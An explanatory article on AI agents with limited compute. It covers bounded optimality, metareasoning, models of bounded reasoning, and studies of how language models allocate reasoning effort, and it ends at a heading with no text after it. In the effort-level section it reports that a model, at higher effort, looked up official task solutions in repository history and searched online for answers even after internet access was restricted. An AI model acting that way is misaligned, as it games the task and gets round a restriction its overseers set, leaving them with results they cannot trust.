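# AI agents with limited compute and their cooperation with humans

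## What it means for an AI agent to have limited compute

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Choosing takes computation, and every real machine can do only a finite amount. The agent's *compute budget* is the time, memory, search steps or tokens it may use before it must act (a token is the unit of text, often a short word or part of a long one, that a language model reads and writes). Much of economics, game theory and AI theory ignores this budget and assumes that the agent can find the best action without any computation. That assumption is harmless for some purposes, but it causes problems when a person has to work with the agent. If the person expects the best possible action and the agent takes the best one it could find in time, the person will misjudge what the agent does next and may also misjudge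 its goal.

Suppose a program plans the route for a van with twelve parcels to deliver. The driver is approaching a junction, so the program has two seconds to choose the order of the stops. There are 479,001,600 possible orders. If the program tries them one by one, at a million a second, it checks fewer than one in two hundred before the driver needs an answer. It returns a route that takes 64 minutes, although there is one that takes 55 (the speed and route times are illustrative).

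Several things could explain the lost nine minutes. The program may have lacked information, such as the news that a closed bridge had reopened. The operator may have given it a different goal, such as avoiding toll roads, and 64 minutes may be the shortest possible round without tolls. Or the program may have had the whole map, live traffic and the goal of finding the shortest round, but run out of time. Each problem has a different fix. A better traffic feed would supply missing information, and a new instruction would correct a wrong goal. If the limit is computation, neither would help, but the program would find the 55-minute round if it had eight minutes to run, even with no new facts.

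In a 1967 example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage imagined someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The bettor needs no more information, because the digit follows from things they already know. Standard theory requires them to work it out, even if doing so costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

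In live settings the limits interact, because facts are still arriving as the deadline approaches. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) describes a toy case in which four blocks of evidence arrive a second apart, the input ends at four seconds, and the answer to a question about it is due at 4.5 seconds. A machine that gets the question at the start can tally only the relevant evidence as it arrives and answer at 4.25 seconds. If the question comes at the end, the same tally isn't finished until 5.25 seconds, which is too late. The machine could instead index everything as it arrives and answer any question on time, but this takes 3.25 seconds of processing, compared with 1.25 for the tally. If the processing allowance is cut from 3.5 seconds to 2.75, the index no longer fits. The machine then has to guess the question in advance, and it answers on time only if the guess is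 right.

### The unbounded agent and Simon's objection

An *unbounded agent* is an idealised agent that finds the best action without using any time or computation. In decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The probabilities are the agent's own, so it may know very little and may be quite wrong about the world, but it never misses a conclusion that follows from what it knows.

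Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI as a field, thought this a bad starting point for a theory of choice. He first wrote up his alternative for the RAND Corporation in 1953, as McSweeney recounts in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, and published a polished version in 1955. Simon objected that the classical theory requires the chooser to specify every outcome exactly, rank all of them consistently and attach probabilities to them. He knew of no evidence that people do this when a choice is complex. In chess, one of his examples, the textbook method for finding the best move requires evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and it is hard to see why everyday problems should be easier.

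Theorists treat the available options and their payoffs as constraints that the chooser must accept. Simon also argued that the chooser's own computing capacity should be treated the same way, as part of the environment, even though it is inside the chooser. A *bounded agent* is an agent whose choices depend on a finite compute budget as well as on its goals and information.

He proposed replacing maximising with *satisficing*, which means setting a level that counts as good enough, searching, and taking the first option that reaches it. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is enough and accepts the first offer at or above that. The delivery program could likewise take the first round it finds that is under 65 minutes.

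### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing describes much behaviour, but it gives a designer no general way to tell a good bounded agent from a bad one. For some problems the designer can calculate the best level to aim for, but not whether a different kind of program would have done better. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard for making that comparison in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

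They describe an agent from the outside by its agent function $f$, a complete specification of what it does after every possible history of inputs. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability, and let $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ be the utility that $f$ earns on average across them. The unbounded agent has the function

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}).$$

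The maximum runs over all functions, including those that no machine could carry out. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game chooses the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian call such a program *calculatively rational* because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started searching. In an example from Edge, a website of science essays, a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't very useful if it takes more than a few seconds to reach.

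So they fix the machine first. Let $M$ be the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs that can run on it. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

$V$ now scores what happens in the world when this program runs on this machine, so slow answers and unfinished searches automatically lower the score. Because the set of programs is finite, there is always a best one. For example, a best program exists for tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, though Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify it.

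In a simpler setting, the machine has several planning procedures, each with a known quality $q$ and running time $t$, and faces a series of self-contained decisions. With a fixed deadline, the bounded-optimal program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. If each second of delay instead reduces the value of the result by $c$, it is the procedure with the highest $q - ct$. The delivery program, which has two seconds, should therefore run the best planner that finishes within them.

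Which program is best depends on the machine and the mix of environments. The best program for the van's onboard computer may not be the best one for a data centre. A program that does best on average over a year of rounds may still choose badly on a given day, so one bad round doesn't show that a better program was available.

The obvious objection is that people usually can't find $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of what "rational" means in the field, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) judge bounded optimality the best available framework but concede that it is often difficult to attain. They report that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein therefore sees more promise in metareasoning.

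### Deciding how long to think

*Metareasoning* means deciding how much to compute, and on what, before acting. It works best with algorithms that can be interrupted. An *anytime algorithm* can stop at any moment and still return an answer, usually a better one the longer it runs. Game-playing programs have long used a version of this. They search a few moves deep, save the best move found, then search one move deeper, repeating until time runs out and playing the last move saved. An algorithm's *performance profile* is a graph of its answer quality against running time.

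If the van in the earlier example had no deadline and waited at the depot until the program finished planning, every minute it spent would delay the last parcel by a minute.

| Planning time | Best round found so far | Time until the last parcel arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64 minutes | just over 64 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 58 minutes | 58.5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 56 minutes | 58 minutes |
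| 8 minutes | 55 minutes | 63 minutes |

The plan keeps improving down the table, but the total delivery time does not. Increasing the planning time from thirty seconds to two minutes adds a minute and a half of planning and saves two minutes in carrying out the plan. Increasing it to eight minutes adds six more minutes of planning and saves only one more.

The general rule, which Russell worked out with Eric Wefald around 1990, gives every computation a value of its own. If $a_0$ is the action the agent would take now and $a_c$ the action it would take after performing a computation $c$, then

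$$\text{value}(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(a_c)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_0)] - \text{cost}(c),$$

and the agent should go on thinking only while some computation has a positive value. Thinking earns its keep by changing what the agent does. If the program already prefers one round by ten minutes, and further checking could shift that margin by no more than two, the checking is worthless however cheap it is. The value is also an expectation. The program at the two-minute mark has no table to consult, and must estimate from earlier rounds what another six minutes would bring.

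Uncertainty about the deadline also affects which procedures an agent should run. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent then acts on the best result it has. Running the procedures in order gives an average quality of 0.25. Running only the best one gives 0.21, by the same calculation, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time.

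Metareasoning, or working out what to think about, itself takes computation. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian reply that finding the ideal course of deliberation for each decision is often harder than the decision itself. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by scoring the whole program, including any time it spends on metareasoning, so a crude stopping rule that needs no extra computation may well score higher than a refined one.

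The makers and users of agents built on language models can control *inference compute*, the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) says they might set an agent's budget in terms of money, time, tokens, or the risk of an irreversible error. An ordinary program fails when it reaches its limit, but Foster wants an agent to anticipate the limit and either simplify its approach or ask for a larger budget.

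Models have done poorly in tests of whether they can divide a limited token budget sensibly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The models could see how many points each question was worth and had one token budget for the whole exam. They mostly worked through the questions in order instead of looking for points they could earn with few tokens. In the longest exams, the number of tokens a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and 0.11 with its point value. The five models that the team ran on its own machines did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. Prompting the models to plan ahead spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it towards the valuable questions. The study did not include the leading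 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

Some evidence suggests that the fault lies partly in how developers set up the agents. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent with an explicit step for choosing its next piece of work beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. It also kept improving at budgets where direct control often levelled off. An agent's budget is therefore a weak guide to the quality of its choices unless one also knows how the agent uses it.

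Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to minds, under the name *resource rationality*. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it as "optimality under constraints". A shortcut that looks like a lapse may be the best use of limited mental effort. In the formal version described in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026), the modeller includes a penalty for thinking in the agent's utility function, and the agent picks the policy that does best on results and thinking combined. Bounded optimality instead treats the limit as part of the machine, with no penalty for thinking beyond the delay it causes. If the delivery program has an idle night before the round, a bounded-optimal version has no reason to leave the spare hours unused, whereas a resource-rational one stops once the next small gain isn't worth the effort. (The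 distinction blurs if the designer counts the electricity bill as part of the outcome.) Russell and Subramanian wanted a target for designers, while researchers using resource-rational analysis usually start from observed behaviour and look for penalties that would make it sensible. This is also a weakness of the approach, because a modeller who is free to choose the penalties can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

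### Human limits and machine limits

People who have to predict a machine tend to start from their own limits. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces the character of human intelligence to three limits. People have limited time, so everything a person learns has to come from well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. These limits compound, since a person who runs short of time cannot make up for it with more computation.

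Limited experience barely constrains a machine when data are plentiful. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated games. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Experience does constrain a machine when data are scarce, such as when a system must adapt to one new user. Machines also face deadlines, as people do. A self-driving van, for example, must decide what to do at a junction before it gets there.

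Limited computation constrains both humans and machines, but an operator can give a machine more processors. The extra compute changes the kind of solution as well as its quality. With a gigantic lookup table, a computer can unscramble any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit into a short booklet. People break a problem into subgoals because they cannot plan all the way to the end, and a machine with enough compute can skip the subgoals. Griffiths thinks Go experts have found some machine play alien because the moves had no recognisable subgoal behind them. More compute can therefore make a machine better at the task and harder for a partner to follow.

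Machines escape the limit on communication more completely than the other limits. A developer can copy what one system has learned into another, or train a single system on experience that many copies gathered in parallel. This works only when someone has access to the internals of both systems. Two agents from rival firms may have to exchange messages much as people do, and a machine that works with a person has to explain itself no faster than the person can read.

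An AI agent's compute budget is much less stable than a human colleague's mental ability, which stays about the same from day to day. An operator can multiply the agent's processors overnight or cut its token allowance to save money, and the change may not be visible on the screen.

### Who has to allow for whose limits

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. One of its 29 research directions is predictive models of bounded rationality, where it distinguishes three cases: people accounting for the limits of AI systems, AI systems accounting for the limits of people, and AI systems accounting for the limits of other AI systems. All three can arise in one delivery. A driver who knows that the program had only two seconds to plan may overrule it when she spots a better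 order. The program should offer her two or three alternatives, not three hundred. If another firm's program wants the same loading bay, each program has to estimate how far ahead the other has planned.

An observer who misjudges an agent's limits can easily misjudge its goals as well. Critch and Krueger give the example of a law student who wants to pass an exam but fails for lack of ability. Griffiths warns that a superintelligent machine that watched people fail to cure cancer should not conclude that they have no interest in a cure.

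Critch and Krueger write that a good model would predict which decisions are too hard for a system with given computational resources and which it can get right. They knew of no satisfactory axiomatic theory that does this. One reason they give is that probability theory requires an agent to assign the same probability to logically equivalent statements, but discovering that they are equivalent can take a great deal of computation. A bounded agent's beliefs will break the rules that most models of agents assume. The most developed attempt they cite, the "logical inductor" of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), comes to obey those rules over time. But it puts no upper bound on what a reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will take.

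Researchers who need predictions sooner use cruder tools, such as the Boltzmann model, in which an agent picks better actions more often, or a search that stops after a few steps. The main concern here is how people can allow for the limits of AI systems, so the driver at the junction must also be able to use the model in her head.

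## Models of bounded reasoning and the behaviour each predicts

To predict what a bounded agent will do, an observer needs a model of how the agent's limits cause mistakes. In the four models researchers mostly use, the agent chooses with random errors, searches only a few steps ahead, reasons only to a limited depth about what other agents think, or acts before it has worked out what its own information implies. Two agents with different limits can perform equally well on average but make mistakes in different situations. An observer using the wrong model will therefore trust the agent in situations where it fails and double-check it where it is reliable.

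A small choice shows how far the accounts can differ. Suppose the delivery program has to pick one of two ways out of the depot. Option A is worth 6, and the program sees this at once. Option B is worth 10, but the program discovers that only if it looks four steps ahead, because B starts as a narrow lane and joins a fast road at the fourth turning. If the program looks less far than that, it rates B at 2. (The numbers are invented.)

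### Random errors

In the *Boltzmann model*, the agent knows what every action is worth but chooses imprecisely. The probability that it takes action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's true value and $\beta$ sets how strongly value guides the choice. When $\beta$ is zero the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always picks the best action. With $\beta = 0.5$, the program takes B with probability $e^5/(e^5 + e^3)$, or 0.88.

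The probability of choosing B depends only on the gap in value, so the distance to the fast road makes no difference. If B were worth 14 instead of 10, the probability would rise to 0.98. The model therefore predicts that an agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of value and often makes mistakes that lose little, however hard the problem is.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe the Boltzmann model as one of the most widely used models of bounded rationality. Part of its appeal is that it assumes little. Of all the ways of choosing that earn a given average reward, it is the most random, and an observer has only one number to estimate. Its main weakness, they point out, is that an action's probability depends on the action's true value and not on how much computation it takes to work out that value. In chess,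 for example, the model treats missing a forced win in one move and missing a forced win in ten as equally likely, because both mistakes give up the same result.

### Search that stops at a fixed depth

An agent may instead choose carefully but look only a limited number of steps ahead. A depth-limited agent follows every sequence $\tau$ of $d$ steps, estimates how good the position at the end is, and credits each first step with the best position it can lead to:

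$$Q_d(a) = \max_{\tau:\ \tau_0 = a,\ |\tau| = d} V(s_\tau).$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the last position in the sequence. $V$ is a rough estimate of its value, since the agent has not looked beyond it.

For a fair comparison, the program still chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 0.5$, but applies it to these estimates instead of the true values. If the program searches to depth 3, it compares 6 with 2 and takes B with probability 0.12. If the depot opens a new gate that brings the fast road one step nearer, the program compares 6 with 10, and the probability of taking B rises to 0.88.

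| Situation | Probability of B, Boltzmann model | Probability of B, search to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B is worth 10 and lies four steps away | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| B is worth 14 and lies four steps away | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| B is worth 10 and lies three steps away | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Raising the value of B has no effect on the depth-limited program, because it doesn't search far enough ahead to take that value into account. A small change in distance, or a hint to try the lane, switches its choice. The program may also turn round halfway. If it sets off along A and a later junction brings the fast road within three steps, it will change course without any new information. This could easily look like a fault to a driver.

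The quality of the estimate $V$ matters as much as the search depth. A program that estimates well which lanes are dead ends may choose well after looking one step ahead, while one with poor estimates may need to look ten steps ahead to do as well.

Chess is a good test of how these errors compare with human ones, because people usually weaken a chess program for human opponents by limiting its search depth. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited Stockfish, the computer chess champion of the time, to each depth from 1 to 15. They measured how often each of the 15 versions picked the move that a person had played on the website Lichess. They grouped the games by the players' ratings, from 1100 (well below the site's average of 1525) to 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions in each group.

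Every version of the engine matched strong players more often than weak ones, even the shallow versions, which should have matched weak players best if a shallow engine played like a weak human. Agreement ranged only from 33% to 41%, and it did not rise steadily with depth, since depth 1 matched people more often than depth 5 did. The strongest version was the best predictor of even a fairly weak player, although it would beat that player easily.

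The same team trained a neural network called Maia on human chess games, with a separate version for each rating group. Maia does not search future positions, yet it matched up to 53% of the players' moves, and each version was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Adding a little search lowered its accuracy by five to ten percentage points.

Players of equal strength can therefore make different errors. Someone who hears that an engine plays at beginner level knows roughly how often she will beat it, but not which of its moves to distrust. This is a reason not to predict the engine by imagining a weak human player. Truncated search is still a valid model of the engine, which does stop at the set depth. The exact depth also matters. The versions at depths 11 and 15 chose the same move in only 69% of positions, so an observer who has learned one version's habits will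 often be wrong about the other.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent whose memory of past observations decays. At each step, the agent infers the likely state of the world from what remains and takes the best action given that belief. The paper's example is a person who looks for a phone in several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. A reminder would help such an agent, but planning further ahead would not. In simulations of a small maze, the paper's method needed fewer than 100 steps of an agent's behaviour to estimate how fast its memory decayed. The researchers designed the method for an assistant that observes a human user and tested it only in simulation, so its use on machines with limited memory is untried.

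### Limited reasoning about other agents

To understand what a partner means, an agent may need to work out what the partner expects it to understand, which in turn depends on what the agent expects of the partner. The agent has to stop this reasoning at some point, and its *recursion depth* is the number of levels at which it reasons about what another agent thinks of it.

The *rational speech acts* model, which Jacob and colleagues take from Frank and Goodman (2012), spells out the levels for a simple game. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one object and says a word. A literal listener $L_0$ considers only which objects the word fits. A speaker $S_1$ reasons about that listener and favours words that would lead it to the right object. A listener $L_1$ then reasons about that speaker. If $t$ is the target object, $u$ the word and $p(t)$ the prior probability of each target,

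$$S_1(u \mid t) \propto L_0(t \mid u), \qquad L_1(t \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid t)\, p(t),$$

and the alternation can continue for as many levels as the agent can afford.

Suppose the depot has two parcels, one plainly purple and the other a bluish purple. "Purple" fits both, "blue" fits only the bluish one, and each parcel is equally likely to be the target. A literal listener who hears "purple" picks each parcel half the time. A speaker who allows for this, and wants the listener to pick the bluish parcel, says "blue" with probability 2/3. A speaker who wants the listener to pick the plain one can only say "purple". A listener who models that speaker therefore takes "purple" to mean the plain parcel with probability 3/4, and one more round of reasoning raises this to 5/6.

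The literal listener knows the parcels, the words and the goal, and has nothing further to search. It fails because it doesn't consider why the speaker avoided the word "blue". Unlike models of random error and truncated search, this model predicts that an agent's choice depends on what somebody else could have said but did not. If the speaker has no word for "blue", even the deepest listener goes back to picking each parcel half the time. An assistant that follows the letter of an instruction without considering why the person phrased it that way has the same limit.

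### Unfinished deduction

An agent can also have all the facts it needs and not yet know what follows from them, like Savage's bettor with the digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this *logical uncertainty* and distinguishes it from ordinary ignorance with the example of a person who knows exactly what program a computer is running but not what it will output. The person can work out the output by thought alone if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, but not if the output depends on a coin toss they did not see.

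Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of B as well. If B is false, the same argument makes its negation certain. The probability of B must therefore be 0 or 1, but an agent that has not done the calculation can't tell which. A bounded agent that puts the chance of a 7 at one in ten is being sensible, but it violates the law. More generally, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent whose beliefs obey all the logical constraints must give probability 1 to the output of every computation that eventually finishes.

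*Logical Induction* replaces those rules with a weaker standard, which it explains through a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. It revises its prices every day as a slow process of proof turns up new theorems, and traders look for prices they can exploit.

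Suppose the reasoner prices the claim "this program outputs 0" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 1" at 60 cents. Because the claims can't both be true, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and pay out at most $1, without running the program. Or suppose the reasoner prices the claim that a given digit of π is a 7 at 50 cents, for digit after digit. A trader who sells every time collects 50 cents a share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. To stop these losses, the reasoner has to lower the first two prices to a total of no more than $1, and the price for the digits to about 10 cents.

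A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days (polynomial time). This is weaker than the standard requirement in probability theory, which is that no trader at all can exploit the agent's beliefs.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard, and that any reasoner that meets it learns to predict patterns in mathematical facts before it can prove them. Where the reasoner can find no pattern, it uses the observed frequency. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and in the limit its probabilities obey the usual laws of probability.

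The theory is of little use for predicting what a particular machine will do by a particular deadline, because its guarantees hold only in the long run and convergence may be very slow. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. The theory also gives no upper bound on ability and no usable estimate of the resources required. The researchers describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

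Even so, the idea of unfinished deduction changes what an observer should expect. An agent of this kind may give different probabilities to two equivalent questions, and it may change its mind without seeing anything new. It may also allow for the limits of its own search. Suppose the delivery program has looked three steps down the lane and still rates it at 2, but has found on past rounds that three lanes in four like this one lead to something worth 10. Its expected value for B is then $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$. With the same choice rule as before, it takes B with probability 0.73 although it has never found the fast road. The program that takes its three-step estimate at face value does so with probability 0.12. (A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, so the choice rule here is an addition.)

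### Inferring the goal and the budget together

An observer often knows neither an agent's budget nor its goal, and has to infer both from what the agent does. The *latent inference budget model* of Jacob and colleagues is a method for doing this, where "latent" means that the budget is not observed directly.

The model assumes that each agent, or each group of similar agents, has its own distribution of budgets, with settings $\eta_i$. At every step the agent draws a budget $\beta$ from this distribution and runs its reasoning procedure for that long. (In this model $\beta$ stands for running time, not for the precision of a noisy choice.) If $R_\theta$ is the agent's goal, written as a reward function with unknown settings $\theta$, then the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

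$$\pi(a \mid s; \theta, \eta_i) = \sum_{\beta} p(\beta \mid \eta_i)\; \pi(a \mid s; R_\theta, \beta).$$

The method fits $\theta$ and $\eta_i$ jointly by maximising the probability of the observed actions. It treats the budget as a given property of the agent, whereas game-theoretic models that penalise players for computation treat it as something the agent chooses.

The depot example shows why it helps to infer both at once. An observer sees the program take A when the fast road is four steps away, and B when it is three steps away. She considers three explanations and thinks them equally likely at the start:

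- B is worth 10 to the program, and the program searches to depth 3.
- B is worth 10 to the program, and the program searches to depth 4.
- B is worth only 2 to the program, however near it is.

A search to depth 3 gives this pair of choices a probability of 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.78. Under each of the other two explanations, the probability is about 0.10. She should now be about 79% confident that the program wants B but searches only three steps. She could not have concluded this from the first choice alone, because a short search and a low value both make A likely.

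Jacob and colleagues assume that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, in which each intermediate result is a small step on from the last. The observer can then test every possible budget without rerunning the agent's whole procedure for each one, which could be very slow. A single search to depth 20 also produces the results for depths 1 to 19, so testing all twenty budgets takes no more computation than testing the largest. Searching a maze step by step, reasoning through levels of speaker and listener, and growing a tree of possible chess moves all work this way.

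The researchers first tested the method on mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. They wrote five artificial agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, then tried to recover the rewards and budgets from the agents' movements. Their model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed a search depth of 20 for every agent. The rival models' scores are puzzlingly low, since choosing at random among four directions should be right about 25% of the time. The budget estimates are more convincing. The researchers' model identified the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model's estimates did not differ significantly between an agent that looked 1 step ahead and one that looked 20. But the researchers generated the data with the same search procedure that their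 model assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

The other two tests used human data. In 948 reference games, totalling nearly 47,000 rounds, one player described one of three colours and the other tried to pick it out. The budget here was the speaker's recursion depth. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the target from the speaker's words 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. With rounds grouped by difficulty, it was slightly less accurate than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. The model's advantage was that its budgets distinguished players by how they reasoned. It treated the weakest players as purely literal speakers and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who reasoned about the listener.

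For chess, the budget was the number of positions that a player considered. The model predicted 44.17% of human moves when it grouped players by rating. The comparison here was with an established method instead of the Boltzmann model. That method fits how far players trust their first impressions over the results of search, and it predicted 43.77%. The inferred budgets again made sense, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. Modelling the budget explicitly has therefore barely improved predictions of human behaviour so far, although it has given budgets that an observer can interpret.

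None of these tests used present-day AI agents, so the method still needs testing on them. It could be easier to apply in one respect, since an operator may have a record of how many tokens the agent used and would not have to infer it. An observer can also treat a language model's written reasoning as an anytime algorithm by stopping it after any step and asking for an answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses this idea to define a problem's difficulty for a given model as the shortest stretch of the model's own reasoning that is enough to reach the right answer. The definition excludes whatever the model writes afterwards, which may be redundant or may even turn a right answer into a wrong one. An observer therefore can't assume that a larger budget always leads to a better choice.

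### Whether language-model agents fit their effort to the task

To predict an agent's behaviour from its compute budget, an observer also needs to know whether the agent uses more compute on problems that need more. Language models generally do, across a broad set of problems. On the test bank in *GIM* (2026), tokens per question rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. In the logic puzzles of *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average use ranged from 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and from 20,000 to 61,000 on hard ones. Accuracy still fell on the harder puzzles. GPT-5, the best model in that test though no longer a leading one, dropped from 83.8% correct to 5.7%.

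*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes between recognising that a problem is hard and deciding how much more work to put into it. By the standard of metareasoning, an agent should stop early on a hopeless problem. Some models do reduce their effort as problems get harder. In a test on research-level mathematics, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed similar falls. The models also switched between approaches more often on the harder problems, which suggests that they abandoned each one sooner. They may have been sensibly saving effort or giving up too early, and token counts alone are not enough to tell which.

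Training can improve how well a model matches its reasoning to a problem's difficulty. *When2Think* (2026) describes a model trained to decide whether to reason at length or answer directly. On a standard set of mathematics problems, it reasoned at length on about a fifth of the easiest ones and more than 70% of the hardest.

Many commercial models also let the user set an effort level, such as low, medium or high. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested how eight models responded to this setting on mathematics and science questions and on agent tasks in a computer terminal and in software repositories. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the lowest effort was enough, but the highest cost up to 42 times as much. A model that matched its effort to the task would have stopped early on these tasks at any setting. Sun and colleagues conclude that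 the setting behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like an upper limit that the model approaches only when it needs to.

Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

More effort also changed the agents' methods. The original repository tasks included a history of changes that could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest setting tested. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and on 68.2% at the highest setting. An observer who thought of effort as search depth would have expected more of the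 same work, not the switch from solving the problem to looking up the answer.

An agent can also fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solves at a lower one. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and their repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that chance alone would produce about as many reversals. The reversals are therefore evidence that a single run is unpredictable, and they don't show that extra reasoning does harm.

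Overspending on easy work also takes the form of reading too much. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, give the example of an agent that has to swap one icon on a web page for another already in the project, and spends several minutes re-reading the project before changing two lines. They measure the waste as

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{act}} - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{act}}$ is what the agent spent and $C_{\min}$ is the cost of the cheapest reliable way to do the task. A score of 4 means that it spent five times what it needed to. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, a policy that began with the smallest plausible plan and widened it only after a failed check succeeded every time, at 85% less cost than the strongest policy it was compared with on success. The simulator does not measure any deployed agent, as Yin and Feng stress. In a small live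 test with GPT-4o, an old model by now, the over-reading was real but milder.

Small models can reason too much on some tasks and too little on others. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both errors when it tested three small models in one agent framework. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning, hit its token limit on 164 of 165 general-assistant tasks, yet none of the three solved more than about 12% of those tasks.

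An agent's token use is hard to predict, both for people and for the agent itself. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined eight leading models on software tasks and found that human experts' ratings of difficulty only weakly matched the number of tokens the agents used. Two runs on the same task could differ by a factor of 30. The agents did not predict their own use much better. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and tended to be too low. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the choices were, on the whole, no better than assigning levels at random.

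Feedback after a first attempt helped more than judging in advance how much effort a task needed. Sun and colleagues started every task at the lowest effort setting and moved to the highest only if an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. On the terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest setting. Some of the gain probably comes from simply having a second try. The method also needs a reliable check of the result, which many real tasks lack.

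## Telling inability from unwillingness

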